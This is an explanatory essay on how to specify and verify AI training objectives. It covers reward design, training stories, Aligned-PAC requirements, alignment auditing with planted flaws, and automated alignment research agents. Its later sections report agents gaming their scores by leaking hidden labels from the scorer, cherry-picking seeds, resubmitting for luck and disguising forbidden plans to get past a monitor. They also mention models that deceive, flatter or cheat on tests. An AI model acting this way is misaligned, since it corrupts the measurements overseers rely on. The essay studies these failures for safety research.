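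*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this advice into a procedure. Developers list everything they want and ask why each item matters. "Avoid traffic" matters because it saves time, "drive safely" becomes "minimise collisions", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". They then look for measurable outcomes that capture each objective. In the paper's example, these are trip duration for time, a satisfaction score for discomfort, and peak acceleration or jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) for collisions.

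Peak acceleration is a poor stand-in for collisions, because a car that hits a cyclist without braking may record a lower peak than one that brakes hard and misses. When a system could game one measure, Shi and Knox suggest adding more until it can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what people want. Here, developers might add near misses and contacts with other road users. A parked car would score perfectly on all of these, so developers would also have to count completed trips. If an objective has no measurable outcome, they should split it into more concrete ones.

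If developers can't observe an outcome during training, Shi and Knox advise them to measure something that causes it. Following this advice can lead developers to repeat the practices that Knox and colleagues criticised. For example, distance from other vehicles affects the chance of a collision and is easy to measure at every moment, but a reward for keeping that distance was among the flawed ones in the review.

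Measuring causes also saves money. Shi and Knox draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects and look for the cheapest set of measures that covers the rest. A measure is covered if developers select it or have covered all of its direct causes. Suppose a passenger satisfaction survey costs 5 units, but satisfaction depends only on jerk and cabin noise, which cost 1 unit each to measure. Developers can then cover satisfaction for 2 units. A standard algorithm finds the cheapest set even in a large graph, but the result depends on the arrows being correct. The graph can't contain loops, so although trip time and collisions affect each other, Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions. If no other arrow led to collisions, the method would treat collisions as covered by trip time alone.

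Finally, developers combine the selected measures into a reward, R = Σ w_i x_i, where x_i is the value of a measure and w_i is its weight. To find the weights, they ask people to choose between imaginary trips. Someone who would accept two extra hard stops to arrive six minutes sooner must consider a hard stop less bad than a three-minute delay. With two measures, each well-chosen question halves the range of possible weights, so ten questions cut it to about a thousandth. With n measures, the number of questions needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to n log n.

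Each question concerns something that earlier answers left open, so the answers can never contradict each other. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that no later answer can expose a mistake, so one careless reply can permanently exclude the right weights. The answers also reflect only the interests of the people who give them, and passengers may care less about cyclists than cyclists do.

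Once developers have chosen the reward weights, they can check them before training. Knox and colleagues recommend working out how much risk an agent could take and still maximise expected reward. If a completed trip earns 1, a crash earns −10 and staying parked earns 0, then driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. One line of arithmetic is enough to show that these weights favour driving at crash rates no developer would accept.

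Shi and Knox report no experiments, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested a related method on highway driving, insulin doses and pandemic lockdown rules. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agreed on a short list of measures. The weights on these measures then came from preferences between imaginary outcomes that differed in at most two of them. Each task already had a true reward, and the learned reward came closer to its ranking of 500 recorded runs than rewards that a language model had written directly. That model's rewards were often no better when it was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward than when it was given no description.

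The 500 runs came from agents while they were being trained on the true reward. An agent trained on the learned reward might discover behaviour that none of those runs contain, so good agreement on them is weak protection against Goodhart's law.

### Arguing from how the model should think

A reward could rank every recorded trip correctly and still produce a car that drives well for the wrong reasons. In 2021, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that developers write a "training story" to address this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) divides this story into a training goal, which describes what the model should be doing internally, and a training rationale, which explains why this training would produce such a model. According to *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?*, a summary of Hubinger's post, the goal and the rationale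 each have two parts. The table applies these parts to a car that learns by imitating human drivers.

| Part of the story | What developers might write for the car |
|---|---|
| Goal: specification | The network predicts where other road users will go and picks a path that leaves room to stop |
| Goal: desirability | Any network that works this way will avoid collisions, provided its predictions are good |
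| Rationale: constraints | The network must match recorded human driving and be small enough to run in a car |
| Rationale: nudges | Predicting other road users is the simplest way to match such varied recordings |

The last row is the weakest. The rule "brake when the car ahead brakes" is simpler and would also match many of the recordings. A car that learned this rule would drive well in traffic but fail to stop if it was the first to reach a fallen tree. Developers who wrote the story down could notice this before training and add recordings with no car ahead. The formula for the imitation loss would stay the same, but the developers would have a better reason to trust it. The story therefore justifies the whole setup, not just the loss, as Turner would want.

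Developers then ask whether every model that fits the goal would be safe and useful enough, and whether the training is affordable and would produce such a model. Hubinger also wants them to work out what happens if part of the story is false. For example, the car might still be safe at low speed if its predictions are poor in fog, but it could hit the tree at full speed if it has learned to follow brake lights.

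Researchers can discover that a story of this kind is wrong. Hubinger's own example was an image classifier that would recognise cats by the same visual cues as people, but *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* points out that such classifiers turned out to use different cues. Arguments about which rule is simplest have to be right before training starts, because they don't let developers check what the network is learning. Interpretability tools could let them check, for example, whether the car's network keeps track of a pedestrian who has stepped behind a van.

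Training stories have been most useful for finding gaps in proposals. *Evaluating OpenAI's alignment plans using training stories* applied the method to a plan to build an AI system to do alignment research. The plan described how the system should behave but not what kind of algorithm would make it behave that way, and it gave little reason to think a good training signal would be enough. The author concedes that this may be harsh, because such a system is supposed to help answer these questions. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* found a similar gap in a proposal to limit an AI system to science and engineering.

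Filling the gaps is harder, because nobody can describe the workings of a large driving network precisely enough to show that every network fitting the description is safe. The method also doesn't cover developers who rely on testing and make no claim about how the network works internally.

### Treating the goal as many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a testing-based approach called Aligned-PAC learning. It starts from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a theory of how many examples a model must learn from before it will probably do nearly as well on new ones. They extend the question to requirements, asking whether a car that satisfies the requirements its developers trained it on will also satisfy others that express the same goal.

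They first explain why imitating human drivers is not enough. Many people roll through stop signs, and an average over ordinary driving gives little weight to rare hazards. Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains a sudden obstacle, and a network assigns equal probability to hitting it and avoiding it. Its loss in that scene is −log 0.5, or 0.69, which adds only 0.000007 to the average. Predicting more accurately where people position themselves on wide roads could lower the average by 0.001, over a hundred times as much, so a far more dangerous network could have the better average loss.

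Aligned-PAC replaces the single loss with a large collection of requirements. Each requirement consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution D of situations and a threshold τ. A driving policy h meets the requirement if its average loss in those situations is at most τ. The table gives invented examples.

| Requirement | Loss | Situations | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive roughly as people do | Distance from the human path, scaled from 0 to 1 | Everyday traffic | 0.2 |
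| Obey stop signs | 1 if the car rolls through, otherwise 0 | Junctions with stop signs | 0.01 |
| Avoid obstacles | 1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | Sudden hazards | 0.001 |
| Brake gently | 1 if jerk exceeds a set limit, otherwise 0 | City trips without hazards | 0.05 |

If T is a probability distribution over all such requirements, the objective is to minimise

P_{(ℓ, D, τ) ~ T} [ E_{x ~ D} ℓ(h, x) > τ ],

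which is the probability that the car violates a requirement drawn at random. Once the car drives enough like a person, it gains nothing from doing so more precisely, so better imitation can't make up for collisions. Developers can also make hazards a large share of T, however rare they are on the road.

### Measuring the gap

Developers can train on only some of the requirements. To find out how the car does on the rest, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure by how much it misses its thresholds. For a collection Q of requirements, the shortfall is

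R(h; Q) = E_{t ~ Q} [ max{r_t(h) − τ_t, 0}² ],

where r_t(h) is the car's average loss on requirement t. The misalignment gap is the shortfall on the whole population minus the shortfall on the training requirements:

G(h) = R(h; T) − R(h; T_train).

Suppose the car meets every training requirement but misses the threshold by 0.3 on 10% of the population. Its shortfall is 0 in training and 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009 overall, so the gap between them is 0.009. A small gap is reassuring only if the training shortfall is also small, because a car that missed the threshold by the same amount everywhere would have a gap of zero.

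The obvious way to estimate the gap is to draw N requirements from each collection, try the car on k fresh examples of each, and subtract one average shortfall from the other. To get within ε of the true gap with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

N = 8 log(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

rounded up. This is expensive when the gap is small. For an error of at most 0.005 at 95% confidence, the formula calls for about 1.4 million fresh requirements and 200 examples of each. Including the examples for the training requirements, the total is about 560 million.

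Developers need many examples per requirement because small samples make the shortfall look too large. Suppose each loss is 0 or 1 and the car's true average equals the threshold of 0.5, so its true shortfall is zero. With ten examples, the measured average will sometimes be above 0.5 by chance. Averages below 0.5 don't offset this because the shortfall is never negative, so the expected estimate is 0.0125. That is more than the entire gap in the example above, and testing more requirements would not remove this error.

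Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reduce the cost by testing most requirements on very few examples and using a smaller number of thorough tests to correct the bias. For a thorough test, they split the examples into two halves with average losses A and B, and compute

Δ = L((A + B)/2) − [L(A) + L(B)]/2,

where L is the squared shortfall. If the threshold is 0.2, A is 0.1 and B is 0.5, then the full sample has a squared shortfall of 0.01 while the halves average 0.045. The correction is −0.035. Adding up corrections for larger and larger samples gives the answer that large samples would have given everywhere. Halving the error then takes four times as many examples instead of eight. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case.

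### A certificate for the car

Developers can get a cheaper guarantee if they only want to rule out a bad car and don't need to measure the gap. They fix the car's policy, draw n fresh requirements, try the car on k fresh examples of each, and accept it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the car violates at most a share ε of requirements by more than γ, they need

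k = log 2/(2γ²) and n = 2 log(1/δ)/ε,

again rounded up, with all losses between 0 and 1. For 95% confidence that the car violates at most 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, k is 35 and n is 120, for a total of 4,200 examples.

If the car violates a requirement by more than 0.1, its average over 35 examples will fall within the threshold at most half the time. So if it violates more than 5% of requirements that badly, it fails a randomly drawn requirement with a probability of at least 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance that it passes all 120 is then at most 0.975¹²⁰, just under 5%. This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the network or how it was trained.

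The 95% means that a car with too many bad violations would pass the test at most 5% of the time. How likely a passing car is to be good also depends on how many good cars the developers produce, as in the earlier example of the misalignment detector. Good cars can also fail. A car that met all 120 requirements, but had a 1% chance of failing each one because of an unlucky sample, would pass them all only 30% of the time.

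A margin of 0.1 may be fine for comfort but is far too large for collisions. A car that crashed in 10% of hazard tests would exceed a threshold of 0.001 by less than 0.1, so this would not count as a bad violation under the certificate. The table shows what tighter guarantees require at 95% confidence.

| Share of requirements | Margin | Fresh requirements | Examples of each | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
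| 5% | 0.1 | 120 | 35 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 600 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 120 | 3,466 | 415,920 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 600 | 3,466 | 2,079,600 |

With a margin of 0.001, each requirement would need almost 350,000 examples. Developers can test for collisions with far fewer by setting the threshold to zero, so that a single crash fails the car. A car that crashed in more than 0.1% of hazards would then have at least a 50% chance of failing within 693 examples. Running that many is practical in a simulator, although the result would be only as reliable as the simulator.

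### Training on the requirements together

The certificate tests a finished car. To train one, developers could minimise the average loss over all the training requirements, but the car could then offset extra collisions with smoother braking. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead propose proxy-boosting, which keeps shifting the emphasis of training towards whatever the car does badly:

1. Give each of the n training requirements the same weight, 1/n.
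2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
3. Try the model on fresh examples of every requirement. Multiply each requirement's weight by exp(η v), where v is the measured loss minus the threshold and η sets the size of the adjustment, then rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat for B rounds. At the start of each trip, the car picks one of the B models at random.

Suppose there are two requirements with equal weights, and η is 1. If the first model misses the stop-sign threshold by 0.2 and beats the comfort threshold by 0.1, the weight on stop signs rises from 0.5 to 0.57, so stopping counts for more in the next model's objective.

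The method comes with a guarantee if two assumptions hold. There must be a single policy that beats every threshold by some margin γ, so the requirements can't conflict. Training must also come within ξ of the best possible weighted loss in every round, where ξ is smaller than γ. If ρ = γ − ξ, and η is ρ/2, then after

B ≥ 32 log((n + 1)/δ)/ρ²

rounds with one fresh example per requirement, the car beats every training threshold by at least ρ/4 with probability 1 − δ.

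Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. Passengers who want both gentle braking and a short trip may have set thresholds that no car can meet together. Nobody can confirm that training a large network has come close to the best possible result, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume this about the training method without showing it. The number of rounds is also large. With 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires 24,355 trained models. Even with unlimited fresh examples in each round, their bound requires about 920 to be sure of meeting the thresholds. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

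The guarantee also covers only the average over the models. If one model in 2,000 crashed at every hazard and the others never did, the car's collision rate would be 0.0005, within the threshold of 0.001, but the guarantee would not protect a passenger whose trip used the bad model.

### How far the guarantees reach

These results all apply to T, the population of requirements that developers chose. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator, cars raised the average speed by blocking a motorway on-ramp. If no requirement in T concerned vehicles waiting to join the motorway, a car that did this could legitimately earn the certificate. Similarly, the coding agents in SpecBench did well on tests of single features but worse on tests that combined them, so a certificate based on fresh single-feature tests would have missed the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that choosing requirements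 that faithfully capture people's intentions remains an open challenge, so they avoid LaCroix's circularity only by leaving that part of the problem unsolved.

Stepwise derivation could help fill T, since each objective and each way of gaming a measure suggests a requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could also write requirements and look for missing ones by studying how earlier cars failed. But the agent might overlook the same things as the car.

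A long list of requirements can also give a false impression of coverage. Suppose developers write 20 requirements for each of ten kinds of conduct, and a language model then adds 20,000 variations on the stop-sign test. The other nine kinds make up less than 1% of the list. If developers draw 120 requirements at random, they will miss all nine about a third of the time, and could then certify a car that can do nothing except stop at stop signs. They would do better to draw equally from each kind of conduct, which requires deciding what the kinds are and how much each one matters.

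The guarantee no longer holds if developers see which requirements the car failed, fix those and run the same test again, because the test has become training data. Using a fresh test for each new version isn't enough either if they keep going until one passes. A bad car can pass up to 5% of the time, so the chance of accepting at least one of 20 bad versions could be as high as 64%. If developers plan in advance for 20 attempts, they can test each version on 240 fresh requirements instead of 120, which keeps the chance of accepting any bad car below 5%.

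The most important question in choosing an objective is how many requirements developers must train on before a car will meet the rest, and it is still open. A standard argument answers it for a finite set of possible networks when the loss on each requirement is known exactly, but the answer is useless at realistic sizes. A network with a billion 16-bit weights would need about two trillion training requirements for its measured violation rate to be reliable to within 5 percentage points. Real networks generalise far better than such bounds suggest, but no existing theory predicts when they will do so across requirements.

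Developers could train cars on 50, 100 and 200 requirements and measure how often each car violates requirements it wasn't trained on. If violations fell as requirements were added, developers would need to know why in order to predict whether the trend would continue. A training story is an attempt to explain this. For example, a car that predicts where other road users will go should cope with hazards that no training requirement mentioned, while a car that copies the brake lights ahead could pass a long list of requirements about traffic and still hit a tree.

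## Judging objectives by results on alignment tasks

Researchers can't yet show in advance that an objective will produce what they want, but they can compare how well different objectives work on alignment tasks. To compare a sparse autoencoder with an activation oracle, they could give each tool to the same investigator and count how often the investigator catches a coding model that lies about its parser. The tools' losses measure different things, so researchers can't use them to rank the tools. Researchers would still have to agree on which tasks to use and what success at them implies.

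### Auditing as a common metric

People who design network architectures agree on what progress looks like: a better design predicts text more accurately for the same amount of computation. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, wants a comparable number for alignment auditing, which means investigating a model for hidden goals and bad habits. An AI agent audits a standard set of models, and its score is how often it finds what is wrong. The value of a tool is then

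P(success with the tool) − P(success without it),

and the job of an auditing researcher is to build tools that make this difference large.

Researchers plant flaws in a model so that they know what an auditor should find and can score the audit. If an auditor reports three problems in an ordinary model, all three may be real while a fourth goes unnoticed. With planted flaws, researchers can count both the flaws the auditor missed and its false alarms. If the auditors are AI agents, researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times with fresh copies, whereas a person can't retake it after learning the answer.

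Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic ran one such test many times with different tools. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data seemed to help the agents most. The audit in which natural language autoencoders helped agents find a hidden motive also used this approach. Marks would extend it to model diffing, which looks for differences between two models. He would give a diffing method to an agent and see whether the agent more often discovers that training on insecure code has made a model broadly misaligned. Researchers often judge these methods by whether their output looks plausible.

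Marks says that his metric is the right kind but isn't ready. In August 2025, his team had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work to build. He thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months. Until then, the team had to use the same model both to improve the agents and to measure them. This is a particular problem in auditing because most of the work is thinking of the right hypothesis, and a researcher who knows the planted flaw could accidentally write instructions that lead the agent to it.

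Fabien Roger, commenting on the proposal, doubts that small gains in the score mean much. He expects most methods to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never, so he would focus on building models whose flaws existing methods miss. Small gains also take many audits to measure. Reliably telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one would take about 390 audits with the tool and 390 without it, and the result would cover only one flaw.

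Richard Ngo rejects the whole approach because he thinks "bad metrics are worse than no metrics". He thinks great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones, and that the bigger an advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. Einstein's thought experiments about riding a beam of light would have done badly on any metric physicists already had. Ngo wants junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, and he thinks optimising someone else's proxy will distract them from this.

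Marks agrees with that sentence. He replies that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real, and that Ngo has given no reason to think auditing in particular is a bad problem. This seems at least partly right, since a researcher with a new theory of how models deceive should eventually be able to catch a deceptive model that others miss. But the theory might take years to become a tool, and its score would be zero until then.

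### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

For similar reasons, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of neural networks to problems that bear directly on whether artificial general intelligence goes well (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The team now chooses problems that suit its skills and measures its progress on proxy tasks.

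In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the pivot by citing Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. SAEBench had similarly shown that the SAEs with the best reconstruction were often not the best for other purposes. Nanda's team therefore advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only if those fail. For example, to find out whether a coding model hides failed tests, they would question it and train a probe before considering a new kind of SAE.

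*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. It cites progress in finding simpler circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation) that are also more faithful to what the network does. One of its main arguments is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. For example, a probe could do well on a lie-detection task by responding to hesitant wording that is common in lies. A researcher who knew this could predict that the probe would miss a confident liar, which the task score wouldn't show.

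A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues, much as Ngo does, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises judging interpretability by a chosen downstream metric, though it concedes that it is hard to win support for slow, speculative research with unspecified benefits when people think time is short.

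The two positions overlap. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows research driven by curiosity, provided that researchers limit the time they spend on it and then check the result on a proxy task. The remaining dispute is over how long to wait before that check. Short deadlines favour objectives whose tools are useful on today's models. They could lead researchers to abandon weight decomposition, for instance, before anyone knew whether it could reveal mechanisms that probes can't.

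### Agents that optimise a score for supervision

Once researchers have a number to raise, they can ask AI agents to raise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried this in April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered,

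PGR = (s − w)/(c − w),

where w is the weak teacher's accuracy, s is the accuracy of the strong student trained with the teacher's help, and c is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If w is 60%, c is 80% and s is 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. With the invented accuracies above, the student would be right 64.6% of the time using the researchers' best method and 79.4% using the agents'.

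One of the agents' methods estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's weak label with the student's own prediction. Suppose the teacher labels answer A as better and is right 60% of the time, while the student's prediction gives B an 80% chance of being better. If their errors are independent, B has a 73% chance of being better, so the method overrides the teacher's label. This method had a PGR of 0.78.

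The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On a maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so the student didn't need the teacher.
- On a coding task, they wrote tests and ran the programs to find out which ones worked.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
- They extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose.

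With 1,000 test examples and the accuracies above, changing one prediction moves the PGR by 0.005, which is enough to reveal the label. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. They patched the environment, and the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating. But because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the 0.97 is still a score they had optimised against, even though the test labels were hidden.

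Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on tasks the agents had not optimised for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human result. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. When they tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved the result by only half a point, within the noise. The student's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, a student with no opinion would leave the teacher's 60% unchanged. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out what the student knew, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

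Testing on held-out data exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that data. Some of the tricks on the maths and coding tasks also worked on the harder problems that Wen and colleagues had set aside to test generalisation, because the same patterns occurred there.

### Agents that repair known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to what alignment teams do. They chose ten failures that researchers already measure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it clearly. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, and each method got about 30 minutes on one GPU.

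Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On benchmark b, the agents' score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that their method closed,

closed(b) = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline),

and they tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. Leaving any benchmark at its starting level gives a score of zero, so a large gain on one can't make up for no gain on another. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model.

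The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then checked whether the improvement extended beyond the benchmarks.

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark the agents never saw | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures | For power-seeking and privacy, it was an unseen part of a benchmark the agents were optimising |
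| Petri, in which another model invents situations that tempt the model to misbehave | The model behaved better on almost every failure | It covers the same ten failures, and one Claude model both invents the situations and judges the results |
| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | The gains persisted | The researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which method to test |
| Knowledge, maths and instruction-following | No method they reported failed the check | The check could miss a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points |

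Petri provides the cleanest evidence in this experiment because nobody used its results to choose a method. The check on general ability provides the weakest. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that instruction-following scores fell after training against each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. No single fall was large enough to fail the check. But if training had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall in only about one in a thousand experiments. The methods therefore probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

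Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while ideas from six researchers closed an average of 20%. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' best method, which Anthropic says did 20% better. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it.

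Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't see results and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and the measurement error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would still be about 8 points too high. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and resources. The result still shows that agents can search for a fix cheaply once someone has supplied a measure of the problem. Their computation cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

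The researchers detected less cheating than in April, flagging 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the flagged attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring.

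In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours optimising for that kind of audit, so 65% may overstate how much better the model would behave elsewhere. The early version had also received some earlier training on alignment-related data. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment, and they didn't test whether any of their gains would survive extensive RL on other tasks.

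### Fuzzy tasks and shared errors

In both experiments, people first chose a numerical measure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much of alignment research has no such measure. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task, because experts can check the result. Deciding what the experiment implies about a future model is a fuzzy task. If developers train agents on people's approval of fuzzy work, the agents' remaining mistakes will be those people tend to miss.

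The argument holds even if agents don't deliberately sabotage research. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model under study. Human reviewers might not look for this mistake because a person would be unlikely to make it. Agents could also produce more research than anyone has time to check, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

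Someone must eventually combine the results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues think that even correct results can mislead at this stage. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming is initially 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the risk is about 0.1%. But suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that there is still a 20% chance the theory is wrong, and that the papers are uninformative if it is. The risk is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

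Other sciences also make such errors and usually correct them when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on correcting errors this way, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous system. They see two ways to train agents for fuzzy tasks. Developers could train them on related tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over, or break a hard judgement into easier ones. Neither method is ready, because someone must still judge the hard task to confirm that the skill has carried over, and existing ways of dividing up a judgement don't explain how to recombine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

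Jan Leike, who worked on the April experiment, is more hopeful. He writes in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He considers automated auditing the best alignment metric so far, though a very imperfect one. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and he takes the company's success against blackmail as evidence that simple interventions work well. His evidence ends with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so it predates the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. Improvement on one measure at one company also doesn't establish a general trend.

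Leike says the hard part of the problem is unsolved. Researchers can still read and understand what current models do, and they rely on this to write training data and evaluate progress. With much more capable models, they would be optimising a test they couldn't inspect or fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team doesn't know why, but its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning.

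He doesn't think this has to prevent automated research. People wouldn't need to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build a system that is as good at alignment research as they are and can be trusted to do it. Where no metric exists, they could write a rubric, let agents optimise for it and revise it when they find flaws. They could also have agents try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results.

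Replication would catch the lucky seeds in the two experiments, but a commenter on *Alignment is not solved* objects that it wouldn't catch a mistake that every copy of the agent makes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and a field staffed by one model would lose that protection. The commenter adds that fuzzy judgement isn't a separate step that people could check, because an agent that writes ordinary research code also decides what to plot and which odd results to mention. Leike's plan therefore works best where people can still recognise a bad result, and it needs reviewers whose errors differ from the agents'.

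### From known flaws to unknown ones

If an auditor finds planted flaws, that is evidence it will find other flaws, but only to the extent that the two kinds are alike. Even if they are alike, a small test set provides weak evidence. An auditor that finds all of ten planted flaws could still miss up to 26% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Planted flaws are also a biased sample, because they include only flaws that researchers thought of and managed to train into a model.

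Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Marks's proposal, worries that today's test models are too easy to audit. Current systems are bad at keeping secrets, so an auditor can often expose them just by talking to them in the right way. He doesn't expect this to work on the systems that concern him most. He also notes that a tool might help an AI auditor only by making up for the auditor's limited abilities, in which case a person could manage without the tool by putting in more effort.

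Marks wants to add flaws that arose by accident. For example, researchers could see whether an auditor rediscovers Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on tests, or the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These flaws are more realistic than planted ones, but they are also the ones that users noticed. An auditing agent trained after the news came out might also recall them from its training data instead of discovering them.

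Researchers could try to estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two auditing methods. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in a model and another finds 15, 10 of which are also on the first list. The second method found half of the flaws on the first list, so it may have found half of all the flaws, which would make the total 30. Together the methods found 25, leaving about five. But this assumes that the methods miss flaws independently. If the model had another 50 flaws that neither method could detect, both lists would be unchanged, and so would the estimate.

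The August experiment hid the benchmarks from the agents, but the agents knew which kind of failure would be tested. In the main runs, they trained models against deception, which researchers then tested for. A more demanding version would have agents repair nine kinds of failure and would then measure the tenth, which neither the agents nor their training data had mentioned. Improvement on the tenth would be some evidence that the methods make models better behaved in general. The tenth could also get worse, since Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can worsen another.

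Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast new failures. Given how developers trained one generation of models and which failures appeared, it would predict the failures of the next, with past generations supplying the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues similarly suggest giving agents the early notes from research projects that finished after the agents' training data ends, and checking whether the agents reach the right conclusions. They also suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, to test whether a method of supervision helps the non-experts. These tests are closer to real research than tests that use planted flaws. But forecasters trained on past generations could fail on the first generation that hides its failures well, because their training data would contain only failures that somebody found.
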